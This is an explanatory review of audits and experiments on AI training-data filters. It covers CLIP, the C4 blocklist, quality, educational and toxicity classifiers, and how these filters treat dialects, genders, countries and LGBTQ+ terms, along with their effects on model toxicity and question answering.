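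*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited another filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is. Curators used it to choose training images for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. At a common cut-off of 6.5, the filter was more likely to keep images with captions mentioning women and more likely to drop those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. Of the roughly 625,000 images above the cut-off, 15,706 had captions mentioning women, 102 had captions with the word "gay" and none had "non-binary". Both filters disadvantaged images with LGBTQ+ terms in their captions, but the effect on gender depends on the filter and on whether auditors look at faces or captions.

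### Language, country and website

The differences by language are much larger than those by gender. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, a language detector classed 35.5% as English, and 48% of these passed the filter. If the whole sample passed at the overall rate of 30%, about 20% of the other captions passed, and the English share rose from 35.5% to about 57% after filtering. The next-highest pass rates were for Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese. Languages that were rarer in the pool tended to have lower pass rates, which is another case of exclusion amplification.

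This isn't surprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. But filtering by language can also remove images from particular places. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the countries that captions refer to in three large datasets, including the one that DataComp's leading filter produced. In English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the total, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Spanish captions from one of the other datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. A filter that drops Spanish captions more often than English ones is therefore likely to reduce South America's share.

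Hong and colleagues examined geography more directly by comparing pass rates across the country domains in web addresses. The domains with the highest pass rates were mostly Western, and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. Using the location of each website's host gave a similar result, although a host may be far from the people in the site's pictures. When they repeated the analysis on English captions alone, the gap shrank and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, but many still had low ones. Language therefore explains part of the difference between countries, but probably not all of it.

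Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next category. Their captions usually describe the picture, because customers find images by searching for words. Well-known American and British news sites also did well, although news sites as a whole were below average. Captions that mention better-paid or more prestigious jobs were slightly less likely to pass, which runs against the idea that the filter favours high status.

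### Sexually explicit material that passed the safety filter

Hong and colleagues checked what explicit material remained after DataComp's safety screening, using a web-security company's categories for 100,000 random websites that supplied about 400,000 pairs. Of these pairs, 4,104 (1.03%) came from sites in a category covering pornography, nudity, extremism and violence, and 1,038 of those passed the CLIP filter. The auditors read the captions from these sites but chose not to look at the images. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, 11 of which passed the CLIP filter. Five explicit captions contained words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl".

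Scaled up to the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, this is about 130 million pairs from such sites, of which about 33 million would pass the CLIP filter. For explicit captions, Hong and colleagues estimate 6.3 to 7.2 million in the pool and 250,000 to 450,000 after CLIP filtering. They call these ranges 95% confidence intervals, but each extends only about one standard error on either side. Proper 95% intervals would be roughly 5.8 to 7.7 million and 180,000 to 630,000, and accounting for the similarity of pairs from the same website would widen them further. The true totals are probably higher than the central estimates, since the auditors read only English captions from sites in that one category.

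The CLIP filter removed about 95% of the explicit captions the auditors found, although nobody designed it to do so. This might partly explain the low pass rates for captions with LGBTQ+ words, if many of them come from pornographic sites. The audit doesn't separate those captions from ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain without them.

Removing every pair from the listed websites would be simple and would shrink the pool by about 1%. It would still miss explicit material on other sites, and copies of the original dataset would remain in circulation.

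### How wrong labels affect the results

Mistakes in guessed labels can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Mistakes unrelated to whether an image passes the filter make it look smaller, because they mix the groups together. With two groups of equal size and 10% of each mislabelled at random, a true gap of five percentage points would appear as four.

Mistakes in guessing people's group are more dangerous when they are related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about loans. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and a poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses group from address assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood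 to group a and everyone in the poor one to group b, and so reports a gap of 100 points.

An audit of an image filter could also mismeasure the gap in pass rates between countries if it infers each image's origin from a proxy, such as where the website is hosted. Suppose a photograph from Lagos has an English caption and appears on a website hosted in the United States. The auditor would count it as American, and the filter would be likely to keep it because of its English caption. Mistakes like this would raise the American pass rate and lower the Nigerian one. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that auditors generally cannot determine the size of a gap from such proxies alone.

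The gender result is more reliable, because the two labelling methods agreed on 95.4% of the images compared. But they disagreed on 254, and the 2.7-point gap would disappear if only about 50 of the male-labelled images that passed the filter were relabelled as female. The errors in the disputed labels would have to be very lopsided for that to happen, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

The race labels are weaker. The nearest-match method was right for 90.6% of 160 test portraits but only 65.0% of those of Latina women, and web images are usually harder than portraits. The method also relies on CLIP's own vectors, so its mistakes may well be related to CLIP's scores. Hong and colleagues therefore describe the labels as showing how CLIP groups faces and make no claim about people's actual identities. Better labels may be hard to get, because people disagree too. Girrbach and colleagues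 had two people label race in 648 images, and the agreement between the two was 0.654 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Is the cause CLIP or the captions?

Even with perfect labels, unequal pass rates would not show that CLIP scores similar images differently, because captions also vary. Most captions in the pool are alt text, the description a website supplies for people who can't see an image, and websites differ in how consistently they provide it. *Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (Bhuiyan, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) studied 120,000 popular websites in 12 languages that mainly use non-Latin scripts. On average, 25% of images had empty alt text, compared with 16% on a comparison set of non-multilingual sites. DataComp's pool includes only images with some alt text, so images without it were excluded before any filter ran. Many of the accessibility labels that websites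 did provide were uninformative. In Thailand, a third of these labels, including those for buttons and links, were single generic words. Any filter that checks whether text describes an image should give a caption like that a low score.

One way to separate the two causes is to keep the captions the same. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) paired each household photograph in Dollar Street with a plain caption of the form "This is a photo of a toilet". They grouped the results by the household's recorded income, so neither alt-text habits nor guessed labels could affect the results. With the same CLIP model that DataComp uses as its filter, the average score was 0.259 for the poorest quarter of images and 0.295 for the richest. The poorest quarter's average is only 0.016 above DataComp's threshold, compared with 0.052 for the richest.

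This is good evidence that CLIP itself contributes to the problem, at least for income. It doesn't give a pass rate, because that depends on the spread of the scores and on the captions that real websites use. Part of the difference comes from the objects. In poorer homes "toilet paper" may be a leaf or a newspaper, so a low score for that caption is understandable. The filter would still remove the picture, and the trained model would have less chance to learn what people in those homes use.

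Another approach is to edit one feature of an image and score it again. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in images of faces and ran them through four image scorers, including the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. On computer-generated faces, the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin. On 210 real faces, the preference reversed and was 6.5 times smaller, and the unedited photograph scored higher than versions edited in either direction. Changing the lightness of the background lowered the score by a similar amount, so the predictor was mostly penalising the editing. Testing the CLIP filter this way would need real photographs and a similar background control. Hong and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

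### From missing images to model behaviour

Hong and colleagues did not train any models, so their work does not show how removing images affects model behaviour. The clearest evidence of that link comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes a safety filter for an image generator. The filter removed violent and sexual images from the training data, and the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions while "man" became 6% less frequent. By the formula above, captions mentioning men were about 9% more likely to be kept than captions mentioning women (0.94 / 0.86).

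OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier generator with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated mostly images of men, and the filtered model almost only images of men. This is a narrow test because it uses a single prompt, but it isolates the effect of the filter. OpenAI reduced the effect by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made rarer, which brought the changes in both words' frequency to within about 1%. Reweighting can't help a group whose images were all removed, and the remaining images may not be typical of those removed.

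How people appear in the data may matter as much as how many appear. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and compared the share of women in training images matching each category with the gender associations of models trained on that dataset or similar data. These shares explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. A filter could keep equal shares of men and women and still strengthen a stereotype if the images it kept of each had different captions. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who were not White.

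## Audits of text filters: which dialects and communities are removed

Auditors of text filters also calculate pass rates by group. Some group texts by dialect, by the area where the author lives, or by how the author self-identifies. Others group texts by the people they mention, which measures how often text about a group, such as gay people, passes the filter, regardless of who wrote it.

### The C4 blocklist

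Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied the list of more than 400 banned words that Google engineers used to filter C4. The filter removes a whole page if any listed word appears on it. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote the list to keep offensive terms out of search suggestions. It is poorly suited to long documents because each extra paragraph is another chance of a match. Of the pages that had passed C4's other filters, the blocklist removed 8%. These pages held 21% of the text and were about three times as long as the pages it kept.

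Dodge and colleagues labeled each page's dialect using a model trained on 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data. The model estimates how likely a page is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English or a catch-all category, and they assigned each page to the most likely one. African American English is a variety with its own grammar, in which "he running" can mean "he is running". The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

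One reason is that some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them. The blocklist includes one such slur in the spelling that many Black speakers use, and a word match can't distinguish a friendly greeting from an insult. Identity terms cause a similar problem. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term and found that terms for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than terms for race or ethnicity. The list also contains "sex", which may be why the filter removed pages about same-sex marriage.

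Dropping the blocklist would not have added much African American English to C4. The finished dataset was 97.8% white-aligned English and 0.07% African American English. The blocklist removed 42% of African American English documents, so without it the share would have been about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must therefore come from what Common Crawl collected or from C4's other filters, such as the strict language detector.

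### A quality filter and student newspapers

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and pages that were popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. It is a logistic regression, which can be written as

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)).

Here xᵢ measures how often word or phrase i occurs on the page, wᵢ is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. Phrases that are more common in the reference text than on the rest of the web get positive weights, and less common ones get negative weights. Many dialects use words that are rare in Wikipedia, books and news, so pages written in those dialects tend to get low scores.

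They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and linked the schools to census data by ZIP code. In a regression covering 968 schools, the average score was 6.9 percentage points higher in a fully urban county than in a fully rural one, with the other factors held constant. Each doubling of local home values added one point, and each ten-point rise in the share of adults with a degree added 0.6 points. By these figures, articles from a school in a city where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than articles from a school in a rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

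Location only weakly predicts any one school's score, since the regression explains only 14% of the variation. Subject matter has larger effects. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion articles, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling the length raised it by nine. The regression on schools doesn't include topic, so urban schools may score higher partly because their students write more about national politics.

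Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of quality. It gave similar scores to news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. Its scores depended far more on the exam question, with essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scoring about 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. These results make it hard to attribute the regional differences in scores to writing ability.

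### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Five filters were quality models, four were language detectors, and one was a set of rules about things like length and repetition. For most of the filters, they simulated two cut-offs, one keeping only the best-scoring 10% of pages and the other removing only the worst-scoring 10%, because curators differ in how much they remove.

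The quality models mostly sorted pages by subject. The filter modelled on GPT-3's ranked 27% of pages from news and media sites in the top 10%. In the other simulation, the same filter removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from estate agents'. All five quality models gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, whereas Hong and colleagues found that CLIP slightly favoured captions about less prestigious jobs.

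Which subjects score well depends on the type of model as well as the reference text. Two of the filters used Wikipedia as their reference. One was a classifier like GPT-3's, and the other measured how predictable a page was to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Their average scores for 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38. Readers therefore learn little about which pages the filter removed if a curator reports only using "a Wikipedia filter."

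Geography mattered most for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an East Asian site as one from a northern European site, although every page in the study had already passed a looser test for English. Lucy and colleagues found two causes. Detectors misclassify English passages that contain many names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. A detector that gives one score to the whole page may also reject the English on pages that mix languages or repeat the same content in translation.

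*Dolma* (2024) reports a more reassuring result from testing its language detector on the International Corpus of English, a collection of English from different countries. Most documents passed even with a cut-off of 90%. The two findings are compatible if the problem lies less in national varieties of English than in the mixture of names, lists and translations on real websites. Neither test covers African American English.

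Lucy and colleagues also found that filters don't always favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even within the same topic, and there was no significant relationship between a country's wealth and how its pages scored. The rule-based filter also treated regions fairly evenly, removing 31% of pages from East Asia and 26% from northern Europe. By comparison, *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) reports that the amount of text about different regions' cultures in the FineWeb datasets varies by a factor of more than 100. A gap that large probably comes mainly from who publishes on the web and what the crawler finds.

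### African American English in current datasets

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same tweet-based model as Dodge and colleagues to look for African American English (which they call African American Language) in 12 datasets. The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 had the highest share, at 0.18% of documents. Dolma had 0.12%, and the DataComp-LM organisers' dataset had 0.01%.

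They then tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, half of them labelled African American English and half labelled white-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters, including language detectors and toxicity classifiers as well as quality filters, gave African American English lower average scores. The effect on pass rates would depend on where a curator set the cut-off.

Toxicity classifiers are trained on comments that people have rated, so if raters who don't know a dialect mark friendly remarks in it as insulting, the classifier learns to treat the dialect's words as signs of an insult. Gururangan and colleagues cite research finding that the ratings of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, match those of conservative white women, who tend to see African American dialects as more toxic. Changing the score above which comments are removed may not help much. When Dolma's developers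 ran their toxicity classifier on Reddit comments from different countries, most scores were close to 0 or 1, so any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 would have removed much the same comments.

Three of the 16 filters scored African American English at least as highly as white-aligned English. Two of the three used Wikipedia as a reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia is formal. Subject matter may explain this. Many of the pages labelled African American English were about hip-hop or listed musicians' names. In the study by Lucy and colleagues, the Wikipedia classifier put 21% of pages from music sites in its top 10%. If so, these filters favour articles about rappers and may still reject a conversation between speakers of the dialect.

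### When the remaining dialect text is not authentic

Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read 1,054 of the C4 pages that the model had labelled African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

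This weakens the comparison of 16 filters, because its sample consisted of pages to which the model assigned at least an 80% probability of being African American English. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, more than two-thirds of those pages were probably something else. The 42% removal rate for C4 is also less certain, because Dodge and colleagues used the same model and didn't have native speakers check the labels.

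Even the pages containing the dialect were often poor examples of it. In the finished C4, the readers thought 51% of these pages were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of that 51% looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the pages that the model had labelled African American English shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of the dialect, but they differ from how people usually talk to a chatbot.

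The three readers also judged that 24.5% of the dialect pages in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a language model to produce. Both figures were higher without the blocklist, so the blocklist removed some harmful material. However, the readers agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance, so the stereotype figure mostly reflects their individual opinions.

Filtering also changed how common some grammatical features were in the dialect text. Before the blocklist was applied, the most common feature was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", but this was much rarer in the finished dataset.

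A filter can have a high pass rate for a dialect and still cover it poorly. Suppose 100 pages in a dialect consist of 60 pages of lyrics and advertising and 40 of ordinary conversation. One filter keeps all 60 pages of lyrics and advertising but only 10 of conversation, for a pass rate of 70%. Another keeps 20 pages of lyrics and advertising and 36 of conversation, for a pass rate of 56%. The second filter would give a model far more examples of how people speak, despite its lower pass rate.

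### Classifiers that score educational value

Many newer datasets rely on classifiers that rate how educational a page is. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model trained partly on one such dataset, FineWeb-Edu, describes that dataset's filter. The language model Llama 3 rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. The curators kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of the original FineWeb dataset.

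FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of African American English of any dataset that Deas and colleagues examined, at 0.0009%, or about 16,000 of 1.8 billion documents. The share in FineWeb was about 0.03%, so a page labelled African American English was roughly 30 times less likely than an average page to pass the educational filter. That ratio probably overstates the effect on the dialect, because the label also covers lists of search terms, which any reasonable filter would drop. Casual writing is seldom educational in any dialect, so a fairer comparison would be with casual writing in white-aligned English.

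Educational classifiers respond to style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by slightly more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing at a cut-off of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they tested with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

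The rewriting may also have tidied up messy pages, in which case part of the increase reflects a real improvement. But if a change of style can move a page over the cut-off, pages in a dialect that differs from Wikipedia's style are at a disadvantage regardless of their content. Rewriting the same pages in several dialects would measure that disadvantage directly.

Some of the error comes from the language model's ratings, which were used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the model, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen pages on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

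### Who a text mentions

Filters also differ in whose names they remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl pages and matched the people named on those pages to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They divided the people into Western and "post-colonial" by origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. The word list is the one used for C4, and the toxicity classifier is Dolma's.

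| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, Reddit links as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Quality filters remove much more text, so a pipeline that used both kinds could easily end up with a larger share of mentions of women than it started with. The designers of the word list and toxicity classifiers intended to remove some of the text that these filters removed. The most common occupation among the Western women whose names they removed was pornographic actor.

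Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The quality filter based on Reddit links kept 69.3% of the sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences with transgender or cisgender terms that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms, so it accounts for more of the flags on transgender terms. Because the sample left out unflagged sentences, these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary sentence about a transgender person gets flagged. A second word list, focused on racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender terms less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), because few of its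 slurs target transgender people.

### How much of the removed text is spam

The main defence of these filters is that much of the web is useless for training. Common Crawl is full of repeated privacy policies, computer code, pornography and pages written for search engines. If one group's label covers more of this material, a good filter will have a lower pass rate for that group, and equalising the rates would put spam back into the dataset.

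Dodge and colleagues tested this defence by clustering 100,000 of the pages removed by the blocklist. Only 31% were in clusters of mainly sexual content, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. They also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither sexual nor offensive. The blocklist therefore removed a lot of harmless text, but most of the sampled pages were the kind it was meant to catch. The researchers didn't do a similar check for pages in African American English.

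The school newspapers are the best evidence against the defence that filters remove spam, because students wrote the articles for real readers and almost none of them should be spam. Lucy and colleagues instead controlled statistically for topic, length and type of owner, and websites from Asia still had the lowest scores from all four language detectors. When they read pages from the topics that filters removed most, they found many product listings, which probably made sense only alongside pictures.

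Deas et al. had less control over the differences between their samples. The pages labelled African American English were about a third shorter on average than the white-aligned ones, and Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both found that quality filters tend to rate longer pages higher. Length could therefore explain part of why the African American English pages scored lower.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged, including one about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's toxicity classifier had marked as toxic. The figure for web text is probably lower, because the sample included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

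## Controlled language-model training with changes in quality, toxicity and age

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters each to find out how filters like these change a model's behaviour (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). Starting from two public datasets, they changed one thing at a time: the toxicity filter, the quality filter, the year of collection or the mix of sources.

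### The filters and the tests

One dataset was C4 without the banned-word list applied, so that the list could be tested separately. The other was the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers and computer code. According to the published settings, every model trained on about 185 billion tokens, so filtering changed which text a model was trained on but not the amount of training.

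Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw trained on comments from online forums. It scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They removed all documents above a threshold and tried 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their quality filter was the classifier that Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models, which compares pages with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It scores pages from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A threshold of 0.975 removes the worst-scoring 9% of C4, and 0.7 removes more than half.

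They also trained models with inverse filters. One removed documents with toxicity scores below 0.06, and the other removed documents with quality scores below 0.5, where a lower score means higher quality.

Three tests measured toxic generation. Two used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web page excerpts, with toxic prompts in one test and non-toxic prompts in the other. The model continued each prompt 25 times, and the result was the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. In the third test, the prompts mentioned a gender, race or religion, and the result was the share of all responses that were toxic.

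To measure toxicity identification, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model in the same way on labelled examples, then tested it on four sets of new examples. The score is the chance that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also tested the models on about 30 question-answering datasets, which they grouped by subject and source.

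### Toxicity filtering

The table shows how the toxicity filters affected models trained on C4, as percent changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92.2 | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
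| 0.7 | 85.8 | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8 | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8 | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Banned-word list | 78.6 | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but made the model worse at recognising toxic text and answering questions. The inverse filter removed only 8% of the data, yet it increased toxic generation and improved the model's performance on the other two measures.

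Each score is the average of the relative changes on its tests. At a threshold of 0.3, the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 84.6% to 55.0%. For non-toxic prompts the share fell from 41.8% to 19.8%, and the rate of toxic responses to identity prompts fell from 3.9% to 1.2%. The score is therefore

(−35.0 − 52.6 − 69.2) / 3 = −52.3.

This matches the published −52.1 apart from rounding. Averaging relative changes gives heavy weight to rare events. The rate on identity prompts fell by less than three percentage points and the rate on toxic prompts by almost 30, yet the identity prompts contributed twice as much to the score. The score also doesn't show how much toxicity remained. Even after the strictest filtering, the model wrote something toxic within 25 attempts for more than half of the toxic prompts.

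Most of the 5.2% fall in identification comes from two of the four tests, so that figure understates the fall on those two. They are the two rounds of DynaHate, for which people wrote examples meant to fool a hate-speech classifier. In the later round, the result fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, which means the model ranked about 24 pairs in every 100 wrongly, compared with 16 before. On ToxiGen, a collection of subtle statements about minority groups, the result fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. A moderation tool built on that model would make about 50% more mistakes on the hardest cases.

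On the Pile, a threshold of 0.3 kept almost the same share of the data (60.1%), but toxic generation fell by only 31.1% and identification by 2.7%. The size of the trade-off depends on the dataset.

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter, so chance could explain some of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. On both C4 and the Pile, toxicity identification fell with each stricter threshold. If the filters had no effect, five results would fall in exactly this order once in 120 times on one dataset and once in 14,400 times on both. Toxic generation also fell with each stricter threshold on both datasets.

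The reason question answering got worse is less clear. Longpre and colleagues point out that a stricter filter also leaves less data, but they did not isolate this effect by training a model on C4 with the same amount of data removed at random.

They recommend that developers prioritize identifying toxic text when choosing pretraining data, use inverse filters for tasks involving toxic text, and reduce toxic generation afterwards by other means. Whether this is good advice depends on how well post-training works on such models, which other experiments have tested.

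### Quality filtering

Quality filters had a different effect. The next table is also for C4 and in percent. Its last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Filter | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Toxic generation, other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.5 | 73.3 | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| 0.975 | 90.6 | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 | +2.8 |
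| 0.95 | 83.9 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 | +5.0 |
| 0.9 | 73.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 | +6.0 |
| 0.7 | 45.6 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 | +3.9 |

Question answering improved at every threshold, even when the filter removed more than half of the data. The mildest filter helped most, raising the average by 2.5%. This fits with Gao's 2021 work, which the survey by Wang and colleagues cites as evidence that aggressive quality filtering can make a model worse at many tasks. Performance on biomedical and academic questions rose about 6% with the mildest filter, although the classifier gives such text low quality scores.

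Performance on questions about books was the exception, falling at every threshold, by up to 6.7%, even though the filter favours text resembling books. However, this group contains only one dataset, and performance on it rose by 1.0% when Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from the Pile, so it is a poor guide to what a model learns from books.

In the published results table, quality filtering made models better at identifying toxicity at three of the four thresholds and made almost no difference at the fourth. The table's caption says filtering made them worse, but this is probably a mistake, since the main text also reports an improvement.

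The rise in toxic generation matters most for curation benchmarks, because these filters would score well on capability. A plausible reason for the rise is that quality and toxicity are different properties. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones. In the Pile, books had high quality scores and the most profanity and sexual content. In their audit, Stranisci and Hardmeier likewise found that a quality filter kept toxic sentences more often than other sentences.

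But the inverse filter, which removes the best pages, also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Toxic generation rose whether the worst or the best pages were removed, so quality may not be the cause. For example, the unfiltered model used for comparison may have scored unusually low by chance.

### How much the results vary by chance

Unfiltered C4 appears twice in the published results, as the baseline for the toxicity filters and as the baseline for the quality filters, and the two sets of numbers differ. The results are 91.2% and 93.1% on one identification test and 89.0% and 87.4% on another, and the rates of toxic responses to identity prompts are 3.9% and 3.4%. The two rows might come from separately trained models, or from repeating the fine-tuning and text generation with one model. Either way, the differences give a rough idea of how much results can change when the data stays the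 same.

For identification, the differences mostly cancel out, and the two averages are within 0.2% of each other. For toxic generation, the second baseline is about 4.5% lower than the first. Measured against the first baseline, as in the last column of the table, quality filtering increases toxic generation by 3–6% rather than 7–11%.

Some of the increase is probably real. The rate on non-toxic prompts was 41.8% for both baselines and between 44.0% and 46.0% for the four quality-filtered models. But it was also 44.3% for the inverse-filtered model, so these results still don't show that favouring high-quality text caused the increase. Training several models on random subsets of C4, each the same size as a filtered version, would help to identify the cause.

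A baseline difference of 4.5% hardly affects the conclusions about strict toxicity filters, which changed toxic generation by up to 52%. It matters much more for the experiments in which Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source from the Pile. Toxic generation fell by 6.2% without books and rose by 4.2% without Wikipedia. Both changes make sense, since books contain a lot of strong language and Wikipedia contains little, but changes this small in single runs could be due to chance. Small differences between curation methods could be too, which makes it hard to rank datasets on such scores.

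### The age of the data

To test the effect of age, Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4 from Common Crawl data collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each version. They evaluated the models on five tasks with dated examples: identifying which newspaper published an article, summarising news, guessing political affiliation from tweets, classifying names in tweets, and telling which of two conferences published a research paper. They fine-tuned each model on examples from one period and tested it on examples from every period.

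On average, performance fell by 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test. The loss was larger on the two news tasks (0.59 and 0.73 points a year) than on the other three (0.23 to 0.28). Fine-tuning on examples from the test year did not remove this loss. A mismatch between the fine-tuning and test years lowered performance much more, by 2.84 points a year.

On the newspaper task, for example, when the fine-tuning examples and the test both came from 2016, the model pretrained on 2016 data was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the 2013 model, 84.8% for the 2019 model and 86.1% for the 2022 model. Newer pretraining data therefore made the model worse on this older test. The 2022 model beat the 2019 model despite being further from the test year, which is another sign of variation between single runs. Across the five tasks, performance fell more when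 the test was newer than the pretraining data than when it was older.

Pretraining age had almost no effect on models with only 20 million parameters, which lost an average of 0.08 points a year. A curation benchmark that uses very small models to save money could therefore miss this side effect.

The study also reports how toxicity changed over time, but only in the data. Later versions of C4 had slightly lower toxicity scores, lower quality scores and more characters outside the basic English set. Longpre and colleagues tested the four models on the dated tasks but did not report how often they generated toxic text or how well they identified it. The lower toxicity of recent web text is therefore not evidence that models trained on it are less toxic. Running the existing toxicity tests on those four models would show whether they are, without new pretraining.

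### Newer experiments on the same trade-off

Three later studies repeat parts of this work with better controls, but none varies a quality filter. All three use models that are small by current standards.

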